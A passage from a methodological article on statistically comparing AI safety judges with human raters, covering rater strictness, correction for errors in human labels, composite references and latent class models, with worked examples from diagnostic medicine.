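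A summary curve can do better than this because it attributes some of the variation to strictness, but it can't remove the rest. In the chest X-ray study, Oakden-Rayner reads the band as running from a sensitivity of about 0.3 to about 0.7 at the average radiologist's false alarm rate. Small groups like that one are normal. Nagendran and colleagues found that the median study compared its AI with only four experts.

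With so few raters, it may be better to compare the AI judge with each rater at that rater's own false alarm rate, and then average the gaps, instead of fitting a curve to the raters. A study can do this if the judge gives scores. In the example, the gaps are 60 − 60 and 95 − 95, so the judge's lead is zero, as it should be. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the human curve. The study should still show every rater as a separate point and compute its interval by resampling raters as well as items.

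Researchers can also ask raters for a graded score. With five or more levels, each rater has a curve, and researchers can average the curves instead of the points. Doctors normally just decide, and Oakden-Rayner dislikes asking them for confidence scores because the scores tend to bunch at the extremes and small changes to the experiment can affect performance. This objection is weaker for raters who already score outputs from 1 to 5 as part of their job.

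### Raters who differ in skill as well

Raters rarely all lie on one curve. Feng and colleagues studied 1,526 doctors in Henan, China, who assessed the pregnancy risk of 192,551 couples. The true label was whether the pregnancy ended in a birth defect. The doctors' combined point fell well below an AI model's curve, but individual doctors were widely scattered. Many were below the curve and some were far above it.

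Some of that scatter must be luck. Only 2.2% of the couples had a bad outcome, so a doctor with 100 patients would have seen about two, and with two, the doctor's sensitivity can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Some of the scatter may come from skill, or from information that the model lacked, such as how a patient looked. Feng and colleagues add that a doctor's cutoff may change from patient to patient, which pushes the doctor's point below the curve the doctor could reach with a steady cutoff.

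To show the effect, they first removed the doctors who had fallen below the model's curve, then split the remaining patients by whether they had had a bad pregnancy before. Within each group, the doctors did slightly better than the model, but when the groups were combined, the doctors' point fell below the model's curve. Pooling can therefore make doctors look worse than a model they outperform in each group. The result doesn't show that doctors in general are better than the model, because the weaker ones had already been removed.

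A random-effects model allows for differences in skill, and its curve describes a typical rater. The curve can mislead if skill and strictness are correlated, for instance if novices flag more cases and discriminate less well. Separate curves for novices and experts help, as in the reanalysis of the 301 dermatologists. Oakden-Rayner also warns that, according to some simulation studies, summary curves may still somewhat underestimate human raters.

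### Compare at a false alarm rate that someone would use

The area under a curve counts every cutoff equally, including ones that nobody would choose. The raters in the example have false alarm rates between 5% and 40%, so the other 65% of the horizontal axis is extrapolation, yet it still contributes to the area. The dermatologists' lead of 0.03 could come partly from this extrapolation. Mastrianni and colleagues use a partial area, which covers only a chosen range of false alarm rates.

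Researchers can more simply pick one false alarm rate and compare sensitivities there. If a company can tolerate flagging 10% of safe replies, the raters in the example would catch 73% of unsafe ones at that rate, so a judge has to catch more than 73% to beat them. Researchers should choose the rate before they see the results, based on the consequences of false alarms and misses.

If the judge gives only yes-or-no labels, its false alarm rate determines where on the raters' curve to make the comparison. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in audio models, flagged 183 of the 186 responses that people had labelled unsafe and 43 of the 314 they had labelled safe. Its false alarm rate against those labels is 14%, so a fair comparison would use the sensitivity on the raters' curve at that rate rather than the average sensitivity of raters who might flag far fewer responses.

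### Strictness in studies of AI judges

Recent work on AI judges has begun to separate skill from strictness, but the studies below don't fit a summary curve across human raters and compare a judge with it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) comes close in one respect. It builds models that predict how annotators label safety, and compares a model that gives only yes-or-no answers with the whole curve of a model that gives scores. The yes-or-no model's result lies on that curve, so it performs as well as the scoring model at the same false alarm rate. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) estimates skill and cutoff separately for language models on trivia questions. A Mistral model was more skilled than a Llama 3 model (1.97 against 1.39 on a measure similar to *d*), but a common measure of calibration ranked Mistral lower because of its cutoff.

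Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measure strictness directly. They use a Rasch model, a kind of model from educational testing, in which the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one are:

comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's bar − threshold for that answer

A rater with a lower bar calls comments hateful more readily. On a scale set by human raters, all nine AI models in the main comparison had a lower bar than the median person. Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to have a higher bar, with a correlation of 0.52. If a judge with a lower bar catches more hate speech than people do, some of its lead will come from that lower bar. The Rasch model can't show how much, because it has no term for how well a rater tells hateful comments from harmless ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model of the same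 family to ratings of news summaries by 17 AI judges and human raters.

The cutoff also changed with the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the odds that GPT-OSS 120B would choose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by a factor of 1.84. The cutoff also varied with the group a comment targeted, and all nine models had a lower one for comments about Muslims. So an AI judge's cutoff can shift, just as the cutoffs of the doctors in Henan did.

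*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's *J* because developers use judges to compare models. *J* is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. On a plot of sensitivity against the false alarm rate, it is the height of a judge's point above the diagonal line that guessing would give. If two chatbots truly differ by 10 points in how often they break a rule, a judge with a *J* of 0.6 will measure a difference of about 6 points.

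*J* suits that purpose, and it works for people as well as AI because it needs only yes-or-no labels. But it mixes a judge's skill with its strictness. In one of their cases, a judge with a sensitivity of 76% and a false alarm rate of 15% has a higher *J* than one with 57% and 8%. On the bell-curve assumption, the first judge's sensitivity would be about 63% at a false alarm rate of 8%, so roughly two thirds of its 19-point lead in sensitivity comes from its cutoff.

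In a comparison with humans, the tuning matters most. Collot and colleagues advise using separate labelled data to set a judge's cutoff where *J* is highest, which is sensible for anyone who wants a good judge. But the two raters in the example both have a *J* of 0.55, and an equally skilled judge tuned this way would have 0.66. A study that tunes only the judge therefore gives it a lead of 0.11 that doesn't reflect greater skill. The study can avoid this by also training the raters to a common cutoff or by comparing both sides at the same false alarm rate.

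## Correct the scores for known errors in the human labels

Comparing skill in this way requires true labels, but most studies of AI judges have only human ones. If researchers know roughly how often the human labels are wrong, they can sometimes calculate the judge's true accuracy. That would support claim 3, that the judge is right more often about a fact. The error rates might come from an earlier study or from a sample of outputs that someone has checked more thoroughly.

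### What a perfect judge scores

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and that the human labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The humans then flag 80 of the unsafe outputs and 45 of the 900 safe ones. A perfect judge flags the 100 unsafe outputs and nothing else:

| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Judge: safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
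| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Against these labels, the perfect judge has an apparent sensitivity of 80/125, or 64%, and an apparent specificity of 855/875, or 97.7%. Its apparent sensitivity falls further because safe outputs are so common that false alarms make up 36% of the outputs humans flag. If half of the outputs were unsafe, the same judge and humans would produce an apparent sensitivity of 94% and an apparent specificity of 83%.

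For any judge, let π be the prevalence, *Se*ⱼ and *Sp*ⱼ the judge's true sensitivity and specificity, and *Se*ₕ and *Sp*ₕ those of the human labels. Then:

apparent sensitivity = [π*Se*ⱼ*Se*ₕ + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*ⱼ)(1 − *Sp*ₕ)] / [π*Se*ₕ + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*ₕ)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − π)*Sp*ⱼ*Sp*ₕ + π(1 − *Se*ⱼ)(1 − *Se*ₕ)] / [(1 − π)*Sp*ₕ + π(1 − *Se*ₕ)]

Multiplying the judge's rates by the humans' rates assumes that their errors are conditionally independent given the true label. Among the unsafe outputs, for example, the judge must be no more likely to miss the ones the humans missed than the ones they caught.

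### Working backwards to the true scores

The correction reverses this calculation. If a group of *n* outputs contains *u* unsafe ones, the humans should flag about *Se*ₕ*u* + (1 − *Sp*ₕ)(*n* − *u*) of them. Call that number *f* and solve for *u*:

*u* = [*f* − *n*(1 − *Sp*ₕ)] / (*Se*ₕ + *Sp*ₕ − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It fails if the denominator is zero. As *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, the test is then as likely to be positive for people without the disease as for people with it, so its results carry no information.

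Scoring a judge requires applying the correction twice. The humans flagged 125 of all 1,000 outputs, so the number of unsafe outputs is (125 − 50) / 0.75 = 100. They flagged 80 of the 100 outputs that the judge flagged, so the number of unsafe outputs among those is (80 − 5) / 0.75 = 100. The judge therefore caught all 100 unsafe outputs and raised no false alarms.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested an equivalent formula by Staquet and colleagues on simulated data. When the errors were independent, the formula recovered the true values well, whether the new test was better or worse than the reference. They also applied it to a study of 261 samples from people with HIV, which compared a cell test for precancerous changes with a biopsy. With an earlier study's estimates of the biopsy's sensitivity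 (74%) and specificity (91%), the correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

A rival formula, by Brenner, lowered it to 50%, which would discourage doctors from using the test to rule out disease. As Umemneku Chikere and colleagues write it, Brenner's formula has the same form as the one above for apparent sensitivity, but uses the apparent scores instead of the true ones. It therefore applies the distortion a second time instead of removing it. It also did worse in the simulations.

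The correction reduces precision. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* (Habibzadeh, 2022) gives a medical example in which the corrected sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 100%. Testing 400 people against a gold standard would have given the same sensitivity, but with an interval from 90% to 100%.

Rare positives make this much worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe, the humans would flag about 57, and the correction would subtract 50 of those as expected false alarms. The remaining 7 or so would have a standard deviation of about 7, so the estimate would be mostly noise. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the formula can give impossible values, below 0% or above 100%, when prevalence is under 10% or over 90%. The prevalence of unsafe outputs is often below 10%, so a safety study may need to include extra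 outputs that are likely to be unsafe.

### When the judge shares the humans' mistakes

Now take judge F, which finds the same outputs difficult as the humans do. It misses 18 of the 20 unsafe outputs that the humans missed, and it flags 22 of the 45 safe ones that they wrongly flagged:

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag it | 58 | 22 | 80 |
| Only judge F flags it | 2 | 18 | 20 |
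| Only the humans flag it | 22 | 23 | 45 |
| Neither flags it | 18 | 837 | 855 |

Judge F catches 60 of the 100 unsafe outputs, so its true sensitivity is 60%, and its true specificity is 95.6%. But its totals against the human labels are the same as the perfect judge's, so it has the same apparent sensitivity of 64% and apparent specificity of 97.7%. Those scores are too low for the perfect judge and too high for F.

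The correction makes F's scores even less accurate by changing both to 100%. A researcher would conclude that F is perfect and beats the humans by 20 points on sensitivity, when it actually catches 20 fewer unsafe outputs than they do.

The correction can produce impossible values. For example, it would put the sensitivity of a judge that copied every human label at 158%. An impossible value suggests shared errors, wrong assumptions about the humans or too little data. But a value between 0% and 100%, like F's, is not evidence that the errors are independent.

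Shared errors matter even more when the AI judge is compared with another human rater. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations that compared two tests against the same imperfect reference. The estimated difference was often only slightly biased, but it was strongly biased when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. The same strong bias could easily arise when an AI judge and a human rater are scored against other humans who had the same training as the rater. Rater C in the first section scored higher than a perfect judge because C shared the reference's errors.

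### Why the FDA says "agreement"

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic tests and often has to assess a new one without a good reference. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends using the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" only for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method. For any other comparison, it recommends calling the results of the same calculations "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

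Judge F and the perfect judge would both have a positive percent agreement of 64% with the human labels and a negative percent agreement of 97.7%. These figures don't show whether the judge or the humans were right on the 65 outputs where they disagreed, or whether the 935 labels they shared were correct. When a new test agrees poorly with an old one, either may be wrong, and according to the FDA "there is no statistical solution" to determining which.

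High agreement can also make a test look more accurate than it is. In the FDA's example, 220 people take both a new test and an older one, and 51 of them have the condition. The new test finds 44 of the 51, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. Its positive percent agreement with the older test is higher, at 90.9%, partly because both tests miss 6 of the same people. The correction from the previous section, using the older test's true error rates, overestimates the new test's sensitivity even more, at just over 100%.

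The FDA advises reporting both positive and negative percent agreement, with confidence intervals and the full two-by-two table, because overall agreement alone can hide large differences between tests. In another of its examples, two tests each have 96.5% overall agreement with an older test, but one has a positive percent agreement of 68% and the other 98%.

Percent agreement also depends on prevalence. In the FDA's 220-person example, positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8% with four times as many healthy people, although neither test has changed. An AI judge's agreement on a test set full of attacks therefore won't carry over to ordinary conversations.

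### Combining several labels by a fixed rule

Researchers can try to build a better reference from several imperfect ones. A composite reference combines them by a rule fixed in advance, such as "unsafe if any rater says so". Majority voting is another such rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal, as three raters with the error rates above show. Suppose that they make mistakes independently of one another and that 10% of outputs are unsafe:

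| Reference label is "unsafe" if | Reference's sensitivity | Reference's specificity | Perfect judge's positive agreement | Perfect judge's negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater flags it | 80% | 95% | 64% | 97.7% |
| Any of three flags it | 99.2% | 85.7% | 44% | 99.9% |
| At least two of three flag it | 89.6% | 99.3% | 93% | 98.8% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 94.9% |

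The "any of three" rule catches nearly every unsafe output but also includes every rater's false alarms. Its accuracy is 87%, compared with 93.5% for a single rater. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) derives this trade-off for chlamydia tests. Each added test raises the composite's sensitivity, and it lowers the composite's specificity unless every test has perfect specificity.

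*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) adds that the results vary with prevalence, so they may not be comparable across studies. The paper attributes this to composites sorting every case into one of two groups and ignoring the uncertainty. Under the "any of three" rule, an output that only one rater flagged counts the same as one that all three flagged.

Typhoid research shows how a composite can be worse than one of its parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) recommends a standard composite because blood culture, the usual reference, misses about half of cases. Its example requires a fever and a positive result from either blood culture or a second test. With the paper's assumed error rates, this composite has a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 88%.

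Suppose a new test has a sensitivity of 80% and errors are independent. Under their assumptions, the formula for apparent sensitivity gives the correct 80% when the test is scored against blood culture alone, but 52% when it is scored against the composite. Blood culture misses many cases, but everyone it flags has typhoid because it is assumed never to raise a false alarm. The composite finds more cases but also labels some healthy people as having typhoid.

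False alarms in the reference distort an estimate of a judge's sensitivity more than misses do. The "all three" rule reduces false alarms, but the outputs that all three raters flag are probably the most blatant cases. A judge that catches these may still miss subtler cases, so its errors would no longer be independent of the reference's.

The rule must also not depend on the judge's results. The FDA warns against using a new test's result even to decide which cases get a further test. A study that sends an output to a second rater only when the judge flags it makes this mistake, and the resulting labels will tend to favour the judge.

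### Correcting the judge's scores with human labels

AI researchers usually apply the Rogan-Gladen correction in the opposite direction. They treat the human labels as true and use them to correct the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues proposed this in November 2025 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where the aim is to measure how often a chatbot answers correctly:

1. People label a calibration sample, which the judge also labels.
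2. The researcher uses this sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with "correct" as the positive label.
3. The judge labels a much larger test set.
4. The researcher corrects the share of answers that the judge marked correct, and calculates a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both sets.

If *p* is the share of answers the judge marked correct, the corrected share is (*p* + *Sp*ⱼ − 1) / (*Se*ⱼ + *Sp*ⱼ − 1). Suppose the judge has a sensitivity (*Se*ⱼ) of 90% and a specificity (*Sp*ⱼ) of 70%, and the chatbot is right half the time. The judge marks 60% of its answers correct, and the correction returns the true 50%. The correction also works when the chatbot is right more often on the test set than on the calibration sample, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both.

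Because the method takes the human labels as true, it can't show that the judge is more accurate than the people who supplied them. The perfect judge in the first example flags 10% of outputs as unsafe, which is the true share. Measured against the human labels, its sensitivity is 64% and its specificity is 97.7%. The method therefore "corrects" the share of unsafe outputs from the true 10% to (0.100 − 0.023) / (0.640 − 0.023), or 12.5%, which is the share the humans flagged.

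Two newer methods also estimate the judge's error rates from labels they assume to be true. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an imperfect judge to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge's estimated error rates within plausible ranges, which helps most when there are few human labels.

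### How many true labels a judge can save

When the reference labels are true but too expensive to collect for every output, an AI judge can help, but perhaps not by much. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, unbiased correction of the judge's scores can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half. The result covers yes-or-no scores and randomly sampled items, and it holds however many items the judge labels.

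To reach a given precision with a judge, a researcher needs at least 1 − *ρ*² times as many true labels as without it, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues show that *ρ*² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is right at least half the time but errs at least as often as the model it grades.

For example, suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 answers correctly. *ρ*² is highest, at 0.44, if the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones. The researcher then needs 556 true labels to get an estimate as precise as 1,000 would give without the judge. If the judge instead accepts 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, *ρ*² is only 0.20, and the researcher needs about 800.

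Dorner and colleagues used existing benchmarks to check the limit. On multiple-choice questions, judges such as GPT-4 would have saved less than half of the labels needed to evaluate any model except the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. It also applies to crowd raters used as a cheap substitute for experts.

The limit loosens when judging is easier than the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. Lee and colleagues asked when a fixed number of human labels gives a more precise answer if the labels are used to correct a judge than if they are used alone. For a chatbot that is right half the time, their formula requires a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote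 for the better of two chatbots' replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

A judge that outperforms human raters may let researchers collect many fewer labels. But researchers need true labels to find out whether a judge does, and once they have them for a sample, they can score both the judge and the humans on it directly.

### When the error rates are guesses

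Researchers often have only a rough idea of how accurate the human labels are. They can still run a sensitivity analysis (unrelated to a judge's sensitivity), which repeats the correction under a range of assumptions to check whether the conclusion holds. The FDA likewise recommends reporting a range of results when an estimate relies on a statistical model that researchers can't easily verify.

Start with the humans' error rates. With independent errors, the judge's corrected sensitivity depends only on the humans' specificity, because their sensitivity cancels out. For the table at the start of this section, the results are:

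| Assumed specificity of the human labels | 94% | 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's corrected sensitivity | 114% | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 64% |

The first result is impossible, so a human specificity of 94% doesn't fit these data unless the judge and the humans share errors or the sample is unusual. Raising the assumed human specificity from 95% to 97% changes the judge's estimated sensitivity by 19 points. If the humans' sensitivity is 80%, the judge catches more unsafe outputs than they do only if their specificity is below about 97%. The judge's estimated specificity depends much less on the assumptions, falling only from 100% to 98.7% if the humans' sensitivity is 90% instead of 80%.

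Agreement between the human raters can help narrow the range. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* uses kappa between experts to correct for their unreliability. In this example, two raters with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 95% and independent errors would have a kappa of 0.46. If their specificity were 97% and they still flagged the same share of outputs, kappa would be 0.59. But kappa also rises when raters share misconceptions, so a higher kappa doesn't necessarily mean the raters are more accurate.

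Then vary the number of shared errors. Let *s* be the number of outputs that the judge and the humans both flag beyond what independent errors would produce. The correction overstates the number of unsafe outputs that the judge caught by *s* / (*Se*ₕ + *Sp*ₕ − 1), which is *s* / 0.75 here:

| Extra shared flags (*s*) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's true sensitivity | 100% | 93% | 87% | 80% | 60% |
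| Judge's true specificity | 100% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 95.6% |

The first column shows the perfect judge and the last shows judge F. In 1,000 outputs, 15 extra shared flags are enough to remove the judge's lead in sensitivity. The analysis should also vary the two assumptions together, since their effects add up. If the humans' specificity is 96% instead of 95%, 8 extra shared flags are enough.

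A researcher who makes no assumptions about shared errors can still calculate the widest possible range for the judge's accuracy. The 2019 review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues includes a method that gives upper and lower bounds for a test's accuracy. In this example, the bounds can be found by counting. The humans wrongly flagged 45 safe outputs, so at least 35 of the 80 outputs that both the humans and the judge flagged must be unsafe. The 20 that only the judge flagged could all be safe or all be unsafe. The judge therefore caught between 35 and 100 of the 100 unsafe outputs.

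This range is too wide to show whether the judge beats the humans' 80%, even though the humans' error rates are known exactly. To narrow it, researchers need a model that estimates everyone's error rates together, or new evidence about the outputs. Without either, a paper should make its claim conditional: the judge catches more unsafe outputs than the humans if the humans' specificity is 95% and there are fewer than 15 extra shared flags per 1,000 outputs.

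## Estimate everyone's error rates when no reference can be trusted

The error rates of human labels are often unknown, so researchers can't use corrections that require them. They can instead fit a latent class model, which infers those rates and the unseen (latent) true labels from the pattern of agreement among raters. Since there is no reference label, the model treats the AI judge as another rater, and its estimates could support claim 3, that the judge is right more often about a fact. However, the usual model assumes conditional independence.

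*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the version that AI researchers still use. Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate how often each person who contributes to a patient's record makes mistakes, and they applied the method to five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to estimate error rates with only two raters.

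### Count the facts and the unknowns

Suppose that a judge and one human label the same replies safe or unsafe. The shares of the four possible pairs of labels add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. That is too few to determine the five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. For example, the first table in the previous section fits two explanations equally well: a perfect judge and humans with a sensitivity of 80%, or perfect humans and a judge with a sensitivity of 64%.

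More raters help, because *R* raters supply 2^*R* − 1 facts and only 2*R* + 1 unknowns. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give the counts for a single population:

| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Unknowns | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

Estimating error rates this way requires at least three raters, including on scales with more than two levels. Software may still return estimates for two. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, a study of foot infections, set aside the estimates from a two-test model because they changed with the starting values, and used a three-test model instead.

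Hui and Walter solve this by using two raters in two populations with different prevalences. The raters' results give three independent proportions in each population, six in total. If each rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns, which are the four accuracy rates and the two prevalences.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine, in 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a Missouri sanatorium. Without true labels, the model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the tine 3.3%. These rates agree well with the model's estimates,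 but the comparison doesn't check the false alarm rates. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, which hardly describes two skin tests.

The equations also have a mirror-image solution, in which the safe and unsafe replies are swapped and the raters are nearly always wrong. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

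### How researchers fit the model

Dawid and Skene fit their model with the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which they call a "slow but sure way" to reach the estimates. For safe and unsafe replies, it works like this:

1. Guess the probability that each reply is unsafe. The share of raters who flagged it is a reasonable start.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were labels, and work out the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. A reply with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an unsafe reply and 0.2 of a safe one.
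3. Use the new error rates to recalculate each reply's probability of being unsafe.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If π is the prevalence, then:

P(unsafe | labels) = π × P(labels | unsafe) / [π × P(labels | unsafe) + (1 − π) × P(labels | safe)]

Under conditional independence, P(labels | unsafe) is the product of the raters' individual probabilities. Suppose the current estimates are a prevalence of 10% and, for each of three raters, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. If two raters flag a reply and the third doesn't, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.0128. The second term in the denominator is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0021. The probability that the reply is unsafe is therefore 0.0128 / (0.0128 + 0.0021), or 86%, so it counts as 0.86 of an unsafe reply in the next round.

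Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a judge's estimated specificity is 100%, its true specificity is probably lower. Their software fits a Bayesian version that starts from a weak prior for each rater. The default prior carries about as much weight as eight earlier ratings in each category, 60% of them correct, and keeps the estimates away from 0 and 1.

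### A case to solve by hand

The arithmetic is much simpler if half the replies are unsafe and each rater is equally accurate on safe and unsafe ones. For each rater, let *a* be twice the accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For each pair of raters, let *c* be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If their errors are independent, *c* is the product of their two values of *a*. With a judge J and humans 1 and 2, this gives three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the judge is:

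*a*ⱼ = √(*c*ⱼ₁ × *c*ⱼ₂ / *c*₁₂)

Suppose the judge agrees with each human 78% of the time and the humans agree with each other 68% of the time. Then *c* is 0.56 for the judge with either human and 0.36 for the two humans. The formula gives the judge an *a* of 0.56 / 0.6, or 0.93, which is an accuracy of 97%. It gives each human an *a* of 0.6, which is an accuracy of 80%. With 1,000 replies, the judge's 97% has a margin of error of about three points.

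Each figure here compares one rater with one other, so the judge gains nothing from averaging. The humans' low agreement with each other shows how noisy they are, and an equally noisy judge would agree with each of them only 68% of the time. If the errors are independent, one-to-one agreement can therefore show that a judge is more accurate than people, even without true labels.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

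Now suppose that on a fifth of the replies, 75% of people make the same mistake, perhaps because they share a misconception. On the other four fifths, 90% of people are right. Judge G always gives the popular answer. It is wrong on the whole of the difficult fifth, so its accuracy is 80%. Its agreement with a human is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 87%, while two humans agree 78% of the time. These are the results of putting either judge G or a perfect judge into the formula with two humans:

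| | True accuracy | Agreement with one human | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge G | 80% | 87% | 99% |
| Perfect judge | 100% | 77% | 86% |
| One human | 77% | 78% | 87% |

The model estimates that judge G is nearly perfect and leads a human by twelve points, when its actual lead is three. The model also ranks the perfect judge below the humans. Because it assumes conditional independence, it attributes any agreement beyond chance to both raters tracking the truth, and so counts their shared mistakes as accuracy.

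The estimates can also be wrong about who is better when only some of the raters share mistakes. Suppose two AI judges and a human are each 80% accurate, and the human's errors are independent of the judges' errors. The human then agrees with each judge 68% of the time. If the two judges share enough mistakes to agree with each other 86% of the time, the model estimates their accuracy at 92% and the human's at 71%. A study with one AI judge and two humans who trained together would instead overestimate the humans' accuracy and underestimate the judge's.

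Walter and Irwig found this ambiguity in their own data, in which three readers had examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. The model estimated the readers' sensitivities at 77%, 64% and 75%, and estimated that the second reader also had the most false alarms. That reader may have been less accurate, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would look the same if the other two had made correlated mistakes. They expect such correlations to usually be positive, because clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients. When the correlations are positive, the model underestimates error rates.

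Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derive the general solution for three tests, without the assumptions of balance and symmetry, and then try it on data for which they have the true labels. The data are three hearing tests on 666 subjects:

| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity of the three tests | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 63%, 75% |
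| Specificity of the three tests | 87%, 87%, 69% | 60%, 64%, 46% |
| Chance of impairment when all three are positive | 99% | 63% |

Every accuracy figure is 13 to 27 points too high. The tests come out in the right order of sensitivity, but the perfect judge's 86% shows that this isn't guaranteed. The fit didn't reveal these errors, because seven unknowns can usually match seven facts exactly. Pepe and Janes stress that with three raters, the data can't show whether the errors are independent, and they "caution strongly" against using latent class analysis in that case. The abstract of the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), states that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

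### Models that allow shared mistakes

With four or more raters, the data provide more information than the basic model needs, so statisticians can relax the assumption that raters err independently. In *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, Erosheva and Joutard name two models on which many others build. A Gaussian random effects model gives each item its own level of difficulty, which raises or lowers every rater's chance of a mistake on it. A finite mixture model divides the items into groups, for instance items so clear that everyone labels them correctly and items on which raters make independent errors. Researchers can also add a term for a particular pair of raters. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* starts by assuming that four computer algorithms err independently, then adds terms for pairs that might not.

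Latent class models that assume different forms of dependence often fit the same data about equally well but give different answers. Albert and Dodd examined this problem in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (2004), and an NIH summary of their research reports that estimates are sensitive to the assumed form of dependence and that it is "nearly impossible to distinguish between competing models". *Latent Class Analysis*, which covers tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that the two main forms of dependence are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

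The Judge G example shows why a model that fits the labels well can still give wrong accuracy estimates. Suppose the labels were the same but the popular answer was also right on the difficult fifth of replies. Those replies would then just be harder than the others, with 75% of people getting them right. Judge G's accuracy would be 100% instead of 80%, and a human's would be 87% instead of 77%. Because the labels are identical in both situations, no model can use them to distinguish the two, however many raters and replies there are. The independence model's estimates of 99% for Judge G and 87% for a human are close to the truth in this new situation, but 19 and 10 points too high in the original one.

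Four raters supply six more facts than the independence model needs, so researchers can test whether the model fits the data. A poor fit is informative, but Walter and Irwig warn that it can have causes other than shared mistakes and that the test may have little power. It's better to decide in advance which raters are likely to share mistakes. The simulation study *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing that decision on how the diagnostic tests work.

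### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

AI judges are poor candidates for the independence assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

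effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

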